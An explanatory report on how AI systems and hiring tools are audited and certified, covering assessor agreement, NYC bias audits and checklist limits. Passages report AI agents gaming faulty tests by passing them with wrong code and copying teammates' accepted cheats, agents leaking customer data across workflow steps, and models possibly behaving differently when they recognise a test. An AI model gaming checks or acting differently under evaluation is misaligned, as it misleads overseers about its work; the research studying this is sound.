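The better rule depends on how the buyer will use the tool. Single-try accuracy gives a fair idea of how many errors to expect if a recruiter checks every output. Consistency matters more when the tool works unattended and one failure could do serious damage. Buyers also need to consider the mix of questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the overall score is a poor guide to how well a ranking tool that reads only text will perform.

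The absolute figures need some care because the team kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, which makes the exam harder for models than a random selection of easy questions would be. Four people attempted each of the 136 original questions, and 90.8% of their individual answers were right. All four were right on 86 of the questions, or 63%. This 63% is not comparable with the models' 86%, because it describes four different people answering one question once each, while the models' figure describes one model answering four questions repeatedly.

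A shared test can also be flawed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit that found flaws in all six physics benchmarks it examined, such as incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. These flaws made leading models look substantially worse at physics than they are. In many cases, the model had solved the problem correctly and the official solution was wrong. Such errors can distort rankings as well as scores, because they penalise the models that answer correctly. Standardisation makes the errors easier to find, because many people use the same material, but they affect every result until someone finds them.

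### Do human assessors agree?

The Fraunhofer trial involved only one team, but Huang, Halak and Kang compared two assessors of AI security in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026).

In their method, an assessor scores a project's security controls from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). A list specifies which files count as evidence for each control. A program then converts the scores into a feasibility rating for each of 54 known types of attack. The program always gives the same ratings for the same scores, so disagreement can come only from the human scores. The team also proved mathematically that a stronger control can never raise an attack's feasibility rating.

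Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source AI projects, vLLM and KServe. They gave identical scores in 18 of the 30 pairs (60%) and differed by one level in 11 of the other 12. They agreed on 11 of 15 controls for vLLM and 7 of 15 for KServe.

Some of this agreement would have arisen by chance. Both assessors gave many zeros, for instance, so they would sometimes have matched even if they had scored at random. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

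kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each assessor used each score, the two would agree by chance on 32% of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

This version counts a disagreement between 0 and 1 as heavily as one between 0 and 3. Weighted versions treat smaller disagreements as partial agreement. With linear weights, a difference of two levels counts twice as much as a difference of one, and kappa rises to 0.58. With quadratic weights, it counts four times as much, and kappa is 0.73. All three figures describe the same 30 pairs, so a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

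Huang and colleagues traced the disagreements mainly to cases where a project's documents described a security practice but no file proved that the project enforced it. For example, one assessor scored KServe's vulnerability scanning 0 and the other scored it 2. A clearer rule could prevent many of these disagreements, such as giving credit for scanning only if a configuration file shows that it runs automatically. Under the team's existing tie-breaking rule, the lower score stands if the evidence is still ambiguous after both assessors have looked again.

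The results are encouraging for a narrow kind of assessment, in which the assessors had to look for particular signals in particular files. Even then, they disagreed on two in five scores. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only two assessors and 30 pairs.

### When experts disagree on principle

Agreement was much lower among the psychiatrists in Jafari, Rust and colleagues' *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the severity of potential harm. Their detailed rubric described every score, and they had practised together in a 90-minute session before starting.

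The team measured agreement between psychiatrists with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. The pooled ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from the replies, and the rest came from differences between psychiatrists and from measurement error. For single factors, the ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers commonly describe an ICC below 0.40 as poor.

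An ICC also falls when the things rated are very alike, because there is less real difference to detect. The figure may be low partly because the four models gave similar replies. But that can't explain the scores for "boundaries", the factor on whether a reply is clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored as 4.

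In interviews afterwards, Raters A and C explained their scores. Rater C gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third psychiatrist, Rater B, gave most weight to empathy and practical next steps, because a safe reply can still be so cold that the person closes the chat. The team concluded that the three were applying coherent but incompatible views of good care. The raters disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could do more harm, than about replies on attention-deficit disorder.

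Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement cannot resolve such differences. They are right about the underlying dispute, though a tighter rubric could still make the scores agree. If the rubric capped the boundaries score at 2 unless the reply states that it comes from an AI, Raters A and C would probably give nearly identical scores. But the rubric's author would have settled the dispute in Rater C's favour, and Rater A would be recording scores that he or she considers wrong. The results would be comparable, but less useful to buyers who share Rater A's view.

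Averaging has a similar problem. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores is more stable than any one psychiatrist's (pooled ICC 0.525), but averaging Rater A's 4 and Rater C's 2 gives a 3, which matches neither rater's standard.

The supermarket chain can expect both kinds of disagreement. Two auditors may differ over whether the vendor tested its latest version, and a rule about test records would settle that. They may also differ over whether it is fair to rank an applicant lower for spending three years caring for a parent. A standards committee can write a rule for that too, but in doing so it would be deciding what employers owe carers.

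### Automated auditors

Software could in principle remove some of this variation, since an AI auditor can apply the same instructions to every system. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested how consistent such an auditor is. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and tries to provoke bad behaviour from a second model, the target. Other models then read the transcript and rate how bad the target's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

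The team varied the background material it gave the auditor. In one condition, the auditor received a real software project as inspiration, which earlier researchers had found makes the situations more realistic. In another, the auditor received transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark. The team ran most combinations of auditor, target, behaviour and material 20 times.

The material had a large effect on scores for reward hacking. With the software project, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without it. With the transcripts, scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. In a follow-up experiment, giving the auditor only a short summary of the benchmark had most of the same effect, which suggests that the transcripts themselves were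 not the main cause. The team found no consistent effect on two other behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who pushes for a bad change.

The target model was the same across conditions, so an audit report could have described it as either well behaved or prone to cheating. It isn't clear which score would be right. The software project may have produced fairer results by making the situations more realistic, or it may have limited the auditor's freedom to find weaknesses. Petri's developers originally intended it for finding problems, and a tool can do that well without accurately measuring how common they are. Comparing models with Petri requires using the same background material, instructions and auditor for each.

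The three judges, from different developers, agreed fairly well on behaviour. Their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic for which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. However, they all read the same transcripts, so their agreement doesn't show whether a different set-up would have produced different transcripts.

### Many methods and few shared standards

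Comparing systems also requires different auditors to choose the same method. Davis and colleagues reviewed research on system integration audits, which examine how an AI model works with other software, its users and its surroundings. These audits are close to what buyers need, because buyers use a complete product rather than a model alone.

The team screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. These described more than 28 approaches, including scorecards, simulations, catalogues and mobile apps. Together they covered 33 qualities, such as transparency, robustness and fairness. Each document covered seven on average, and one covered 18. At most two of the 58 (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification.

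Many documents treated measurements of a model as measurements of the whole system. In one, researchers said they were auditing systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them. A hospital could not tell from such results what happens when a doctor uses the product on a busy ward.

The review describes research more than commercial practice. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method without applying an existing one, and researchers are rewarded for inventing new methods. The team also excluded ISO standards and searched in November 2024, before ISO published its rules for AI certifiers.

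### Can buyers read a certificate?

Even if the assessors of the two ranking tools used the same protocol and reached reliable results, the chain's managers would still have to understand what the certificates mean. Experiments suggest that a label often has little effect on ordinary users.

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in an online experiment to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest some of it. One of four groups read about an AI adviser but was told nothing about quality checks. A second group read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified the AI, and a third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

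| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1–5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

Trust and investment did not differ significantly between the three AI groups. Only the feeling of understanding rose significantly, and people may feel that they understand a system better when they don't. At the end, the team told participants that their adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. This news affected trust much more than the certificate or the proof did.

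The money was imaginary, and the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect reliably. The description of the certified adviser also told participants that certification did not ensure that the AI worked correctly. This warning is accurate and similar to the notice on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Participants may have understood it correctly and therefore taken no reassurance from the TÜV name.

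A second experiment tested the effect of wording rather than certificates. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a text about either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" for cars. Participants then judged three situations in which AI helped with planning a route, parking or steering. The label did not significantly change how accountable they held the AI, how much they blamed it, or how confident they would feel using it. In a questionnaire afterwards, the "trustworthy" group rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

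Those were two significant results among eight questions, so one or both could be due to chance. Every participant saw one of the two labels, so the study can't show what a label does compared with no label. But if the effect on benevolence is real, it is slightly worrying, because the word led people to credit a parking aid with good intentions.

Other research is mixed. Fischer and colleagues cite one study in which labels raised users' trust in AI and another that found no effect. One proposed explanation is that labels raise trust only up to a certain level.

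Average trust is a limited measure of a certificate's success. A useful certificate would raise trust in good systems and leave it low for bad ones. An experiment in which everyone sees a similar adviser can't test this, because participants can't choose between better and worse systems.

People may also misunderstand what a seal certifies. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor on WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered the shop's business and security practices, but it raised consumers' expectations of the products.

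Certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) used independent data on website safety to compare websites with and without trust seals. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants deserved trust, and dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than reputable ones. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, were of better quality.

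AI vendors differ greatly from the websites Edelman studied, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit involves far more checking than a TRUSTe seal did. But the vendor still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can pass the audit even if its tool performs badly. If buyers take the certificate as proof of a good tool, the vendors with the weakest tools have the most to gain from certification.

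## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits show?

Certification is voluntary for vendors, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring tools. The city enacted the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

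According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, employers and employment agencies may use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. Violations carry civil penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

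The auditor calculates how often the tool favours applicants of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. No result counts as a failure, so an employer could publish figures showing that its tool advances white applicants at five times the rate of Black applicants and keep using it without breaching Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, but different agencies enforce them. Wright and colleagues explain that the law relies on publicity, because applicants can avoid employers whose tools look unfair, which gives employers and vendors a reason to choose fairer ones.

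### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Some tools sort applicants into those who advance and those who don't. For these, the auditor first calculates a selection rate for each group:

selection rate = applicants who advance / applicants the tool assesses

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. The men's ratio is 1, the highest possible value.

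Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines, US agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group even if it looks neutral. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8. If one fewer had advanced, their ratio would be 0.78. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 does not adopt it, but researchers commonly use it to interpret the audits.

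For tools that instead give each applicant a score, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), call this cut-off unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds. In the earlier example of 600 men and 400 women, the women's ratio was 0.77 for the top 100 places. If 305 men and 195 women scored above the median, an employer that interviewed only the top 100 applicants would publish a ratio of 0.96.

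### Why a missing audit proves little

In late 2023, about five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audits as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the supermarket chain gives equal weight to the tool's ranking and to an interview, it needs no audit, but a competitor using the same tool would need one if it gave the ranking more weight. Each employer makes this judgement about itself, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge it.

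Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell why an employer has no visible audit. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have done the audit and hidden the results, or put them on a page that nobody can find. The 5% figure therefore measures only visible compliance, and the remaining employers cannot all be counted as violators.

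Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad result. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with low ratios could help someone bring one. The published audits may therefore show better results than the unpublished ones. Gerchick and colleagues count 13 distinct reports in the earlier study, containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this high share.

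The narrow scope resulted partly from lobbying. Groves and colleagues analysed public comments on the draft rules and interviewed auditors. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, Groves's team found that industry pressure influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy.

### 116 audits in 44 reports

Gerchick and colleagues made a larger count, spending hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team came from universities and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software. The city keeps no central register, so they had to search the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports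 covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because an audit contains many ratios. It can contain 23, with two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 60% of audits with 23 ratios would include at least one below 0.8.

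Small groups can have low ratios by chance, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate either. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of advancing, and one group has only 20 applicants. Seven or fewer of them will advance about 13% of the time. If the most selected group's rate is 50%, the small group's ratio will then be 0.7 or less.

All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex. The team treated each tool's results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, and 23% of these sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear trend.

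In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the law requires comparing every group with the most selected one. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, in its audits of tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI combined data in a way that sometimes made a less selected group the basis for comparison. One other audit had ratios above 1 because the auditor ignored groups below the 2% limit when choosing the basis for comparison but still published their ratios. If one of these small groups has a selection rate of 60% and the highest rate among the larger groups is 50%, the small group's ratio is 1.2.

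Ratios above 1 make audits hard to compare, though they don't necessarily hide discrimination. In the last example, a larger group with a selection rate of 45% would get a ratio of 0.9 from this auditor, which passes the four-fifths rule, and 0.75 under the legal definition, which fails it.

The meaning of "selected" can also vary. Two of the audited tools checked for signs of cheating in tests, one of them by detecting plagiarism, so applicants would not want to be selected. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of impact ratios. In other audits, a group's published selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. The team recorded these figures as published.

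### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants don't always state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for a large majority. The law requires the auditor to report how many people the calculations leave out, but not how those people fared.

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants, all women, didn't state their sex. If none of them advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all of them advanced, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1.0. The published ratio of 0.8 could therefore reflect anything from a serious disparity to none.

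Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits. If *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then

s / (n + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio. The lower end was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios.

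The calculation assumes, for each group in turn, that all the missing applicants belong to that group. This assumption is extreme and unlikely to be true, and it especially affects small groups. If an audit has only four known Native Hawaiian applicants, two of whom advanced, and the highest selection rate is 50%, then 20 unknown applicants widen the range to 0.17–1.83. Ranges like this probably account for a good part of the 70%.

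The team also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, ten of the 20 would then be women. If the men's selection rate stayed at 50%, the women's ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91. Among the published ratios, the share with a lower end below 0.8 fell to 28%. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that the missing applicants resemble the known ones. Both percentages measure how many published ratios are too uncertain to rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools breach it.

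The team recommends that auditors publish such ranges and also report how many of the unknown applicants advanced. The second figure would not narrow the range much without better information about the applicants themselves. Suppose nine of the 20 unknown applicants advanced. The women's ratio would be 0.82 if all 20 were women, but if nobody knows how many were women, it could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 1.0, depending on the sex of the nine who advanced.

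### Pooled data and invented data

An audit may also contain little or no information about the employer that publishes it. The law allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the supermarket chain sets a strict threshold, and 50 of its 100 male applicants advance but only 30 of its 100 female applicants do. The chain's impact ratio is 0.6. The auditor then adds records from other employers, where 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women advanced. The chain can publish the pooled ratio, which is 0.96.

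Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer itself. The team found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers, which the law permits, could explain this, but the reports did not make clear when or why results were repeated.

If too few real records exist for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. About 75% of the reports used real records and 16% used test data, while the team could not identify the source for the other 9%. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores don't depend on an applicant's sex, so an audit of them is bound to look fair even if the tool discriminates against real applicants. Another report's test data gave every group exactly the same selection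 rate.

Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. Employers usually lease the audited tools, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. Some of the auditors also worried that the law is so open to interpretation that a dishonest employer could pick favourable data, or follow the law's wording while defeating its purpose.

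Despite these limits, some reports drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". BABL AI, whose staff designed the criterion audit, gave the vendor Eightfold's matching tool "passed" verdicts in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The team found no published BABL AI audit with a failing verdict. The firm's auditing may be lenient, or employers and vendors may fix or abandon failing tools before anything is published.

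Repeating the audits every year did not guarantee new evidence either. The team found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Most reports gave no version number for the tool, so a reader who saw a ratio rise from 0.78 to 0.85 could not tell whether the vendor had changed the tool, the applicants had changed or the auditor had chosen different data.

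### Enforcement by complaint

Most of these faults occurred in audits that followed the rules, but the city was also poorly prepared to catch audits that broke them. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told the city council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

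The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that a hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying, particularly as applicants rarely know whether a tool has assessed them or whether the law covers it.

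The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these violations, but the difference suggests that the department's reviewers were not looking closely. They had not used the department's own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

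All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU, so neither count covers employers that published nothing, where the most serious violations would be. Wright and colleagues had read the law as not letting the department investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempted it.

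Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and produced most of those with ratios above 1, so they have an interest in how strictly the city checks them. According to their account of the city's response, which is more detailed than DLA Piper's, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and checks on whether employers repeat the audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it would be unlikely to find any without looking beyond complaints and published audits.

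The department has since become more aggressive in general. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases from his first months over issues such as delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies. None involves a hiring algorithm. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It also noted that the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division.

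More inspectors could find employers that hide an audit or never commission one. They could also reject ratios above 1, which the legal definition rules out. They could do little about an employer that gives a tool's ranking slightly less weight than an interview, because the law's scope would have to change before that tool needed an audit. An employer that followed every rule could still publish a pooled ratio, measured at the median, with the race of half the applicants unknown.

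### What publication made visible

Local Law 144 did let anyone read some of the selection rates by race for companies' hiring software. Federal regulators would normally have to pursue a discrimination complaint to see such rates. Because the reports were public, Gerchick and colleagues could discover the random scores, the repeated results and the extent of the missing data, and they have released their dataset for others to use. The city's own review of 32 companies depended on lists that outside researchers had made.

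Some employers and auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues could verify its data. They recommend a public register, a standard machine-readable format and a ban on overwriting old audits. These changes would cost little compared with better audits and would make it much easier to see which employers had stopped publishing.

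Job seekers gained less. Wright and colleagues found that the reports and notices were hard to find and use. They also concluded that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different combinations of duties that other states have since chosen. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires employers to give notice rather than commission bias audits. But Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers there will have some reason to test their tools and keep the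 results.

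## Why do checklists miss ethical problems that emerge in use?

An emergent issue is a harm or ethical problem that arises from use, context, change or interaction and was not visible when the criteria were written. Static checklists tend to miss such issues for several reasons. A New York City bias audit, for example, would not reveal that the ranking tool puts carers at the bottom. The city could add career breaks to its list, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

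### The list closes before use begins

Most tools for ethical AI cover the period before launch. In *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) examined 17 earlier reviews of checklists, toolkits, frameworks and similar tools, with a focus on health care. Most of the tools were for people designing and developing AI systems. Tools to guide use and monitoring were "largely absent", perhaps because the companies that build AI systems also create many of the tools.

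The team also found little evidence that the aids work. One of the 17 reviews reported that none of the aids it covered came with an explanation of how the makers had made sure the aid was valid and reliable. The team finished its search in May 2023, so it missed anything newer.

Companies also tend to stop assessing fairness once a product launches. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) interviewed people who build AI products. Most said their teams tracked speed, revenue or user numbers after launch, but the teams typically did not track fairness, even if they had assessed it beforehand.

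### Context changes what an item means

Suppose the ranking tool's vendor truthfully ticks "tested on representative applications". The supermarket chain later uses the tool to choose which staff to promote. The tick is still on the form, but the vendor never tested the tool on the people it now affects.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an assessor can miss by ignoring context. The team wrote 100 pairs of workflows in which an AI agent carries out an office task in several steps, using tools such as email and databases. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but in one, the earlier steps make that action a breach of company rules. For example, sending a customer a copy of an order notification is harmless if the address belongs to the customer who placed the order, but it leaks data if an earlier step attached someone else's address.

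An AI model then judged the final actions, and it detected 9% of the violations when it was given only the action and the rules. It detected 96% when it was also given the earlier steps and the relevant records and worked out the resulting state of the task. It still accepted 94% of the harmless twins, so it was not flagging everything. Access to the earlier steps was not enough by itself, since a rule-based safeguard that read them without working out the resulting state left 92% of the violations in place.

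The team deliberately wrote cases in which the final action looks harmless, so the 9% does not estimate how many violations a simple check would catch in ordinary work. The team therefore also examined four weeks of records from a marketing agent at an online retailer. Taking the earlier steps into account raised detection there by 49 percentage points, compared with 87 in the benchmark. The agent looked good on the retailer's usual measures, completing 92% of its tasks, with 8% of workflows ending in a violation. But among the workflows that the team classed as risky, 61% contained a violation that nothing had blocked, such as a draft with internal prices that was about to go to an outside platform. The 61% covers only those risky workflows, so it does not mean that most of the agent's work broke the rules.

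### Harm arises between parts that each pass

Some of the workflows contain no faulty step. In one, an agent prepares a review for a marketing partner. It selects the most frequent buyers, exports some fields about them, summarises the group and fills in the partner's form. Each step is routine, but the finished form combines customers' identifying details with their purchase histories, a combination the company's rules forbid sharing.

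Agents can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

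Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Besides the teammate's example, the team instructions added a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this sentence and no examples, single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases. In another experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, and a single one raised the rate from 44% to 96%. This increase is still very large, and it is a fairer measure of the example's effect than the jump from 7% to 94%.

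Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

The effect depended on the model and the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real companies. Still, the results show that evaluators can badly misjudge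 a team if they test one agent at a time, just as they can misjudge a whole product if they measure only the model.

### People adapt to the system

Recruiters who find the ranking tool useful may stop reading applications below the first page. Applicants may learn which phrases raise their rank and copy them from each other. A vendor that tested the tool with old applications and attentive recruiters would not have measured either change.

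People adapt to checklists as well. Madaio and colleagues recount that a series of airline crashes in the 1980s led researchers to study how pilots used their pre-flight checklists. Pilots sometimes skipped or bundled items because they thought other checks covered the same thing, and so missed critical actions. Manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own ways of working.

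Some AI models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in an assessment than in use.

### Values conflict, and no box records the trade-off

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm for checking welfare applications shows how much a checklist item like "tested for bias" can miss. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

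In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each application for benefits and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city designed an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the screening, aiming to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

The city's precautions were extensive:

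- It used a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, with 15 inputs such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes.
- It assessed the effects on data protection and human rights, and published a description of the system. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry adds that staff received training in how to use the results and that an employee reviewed every flag before an investigation began.
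- It consulted the consulting firm Deloitte, its own data protection officer and the city's Personal Data Commission, all of which approved.
- It consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on benefits.

The council's comments led the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) accurately credits the council with "valuable input". The city could also have truthfully ticked a checklist box marked "affected people consulted", even though those people wanted the project stopped.

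The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. But whether this made the model unfair depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published the following figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
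| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

"Blameless" here means the application did not warrant an investigation. Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the fourth.

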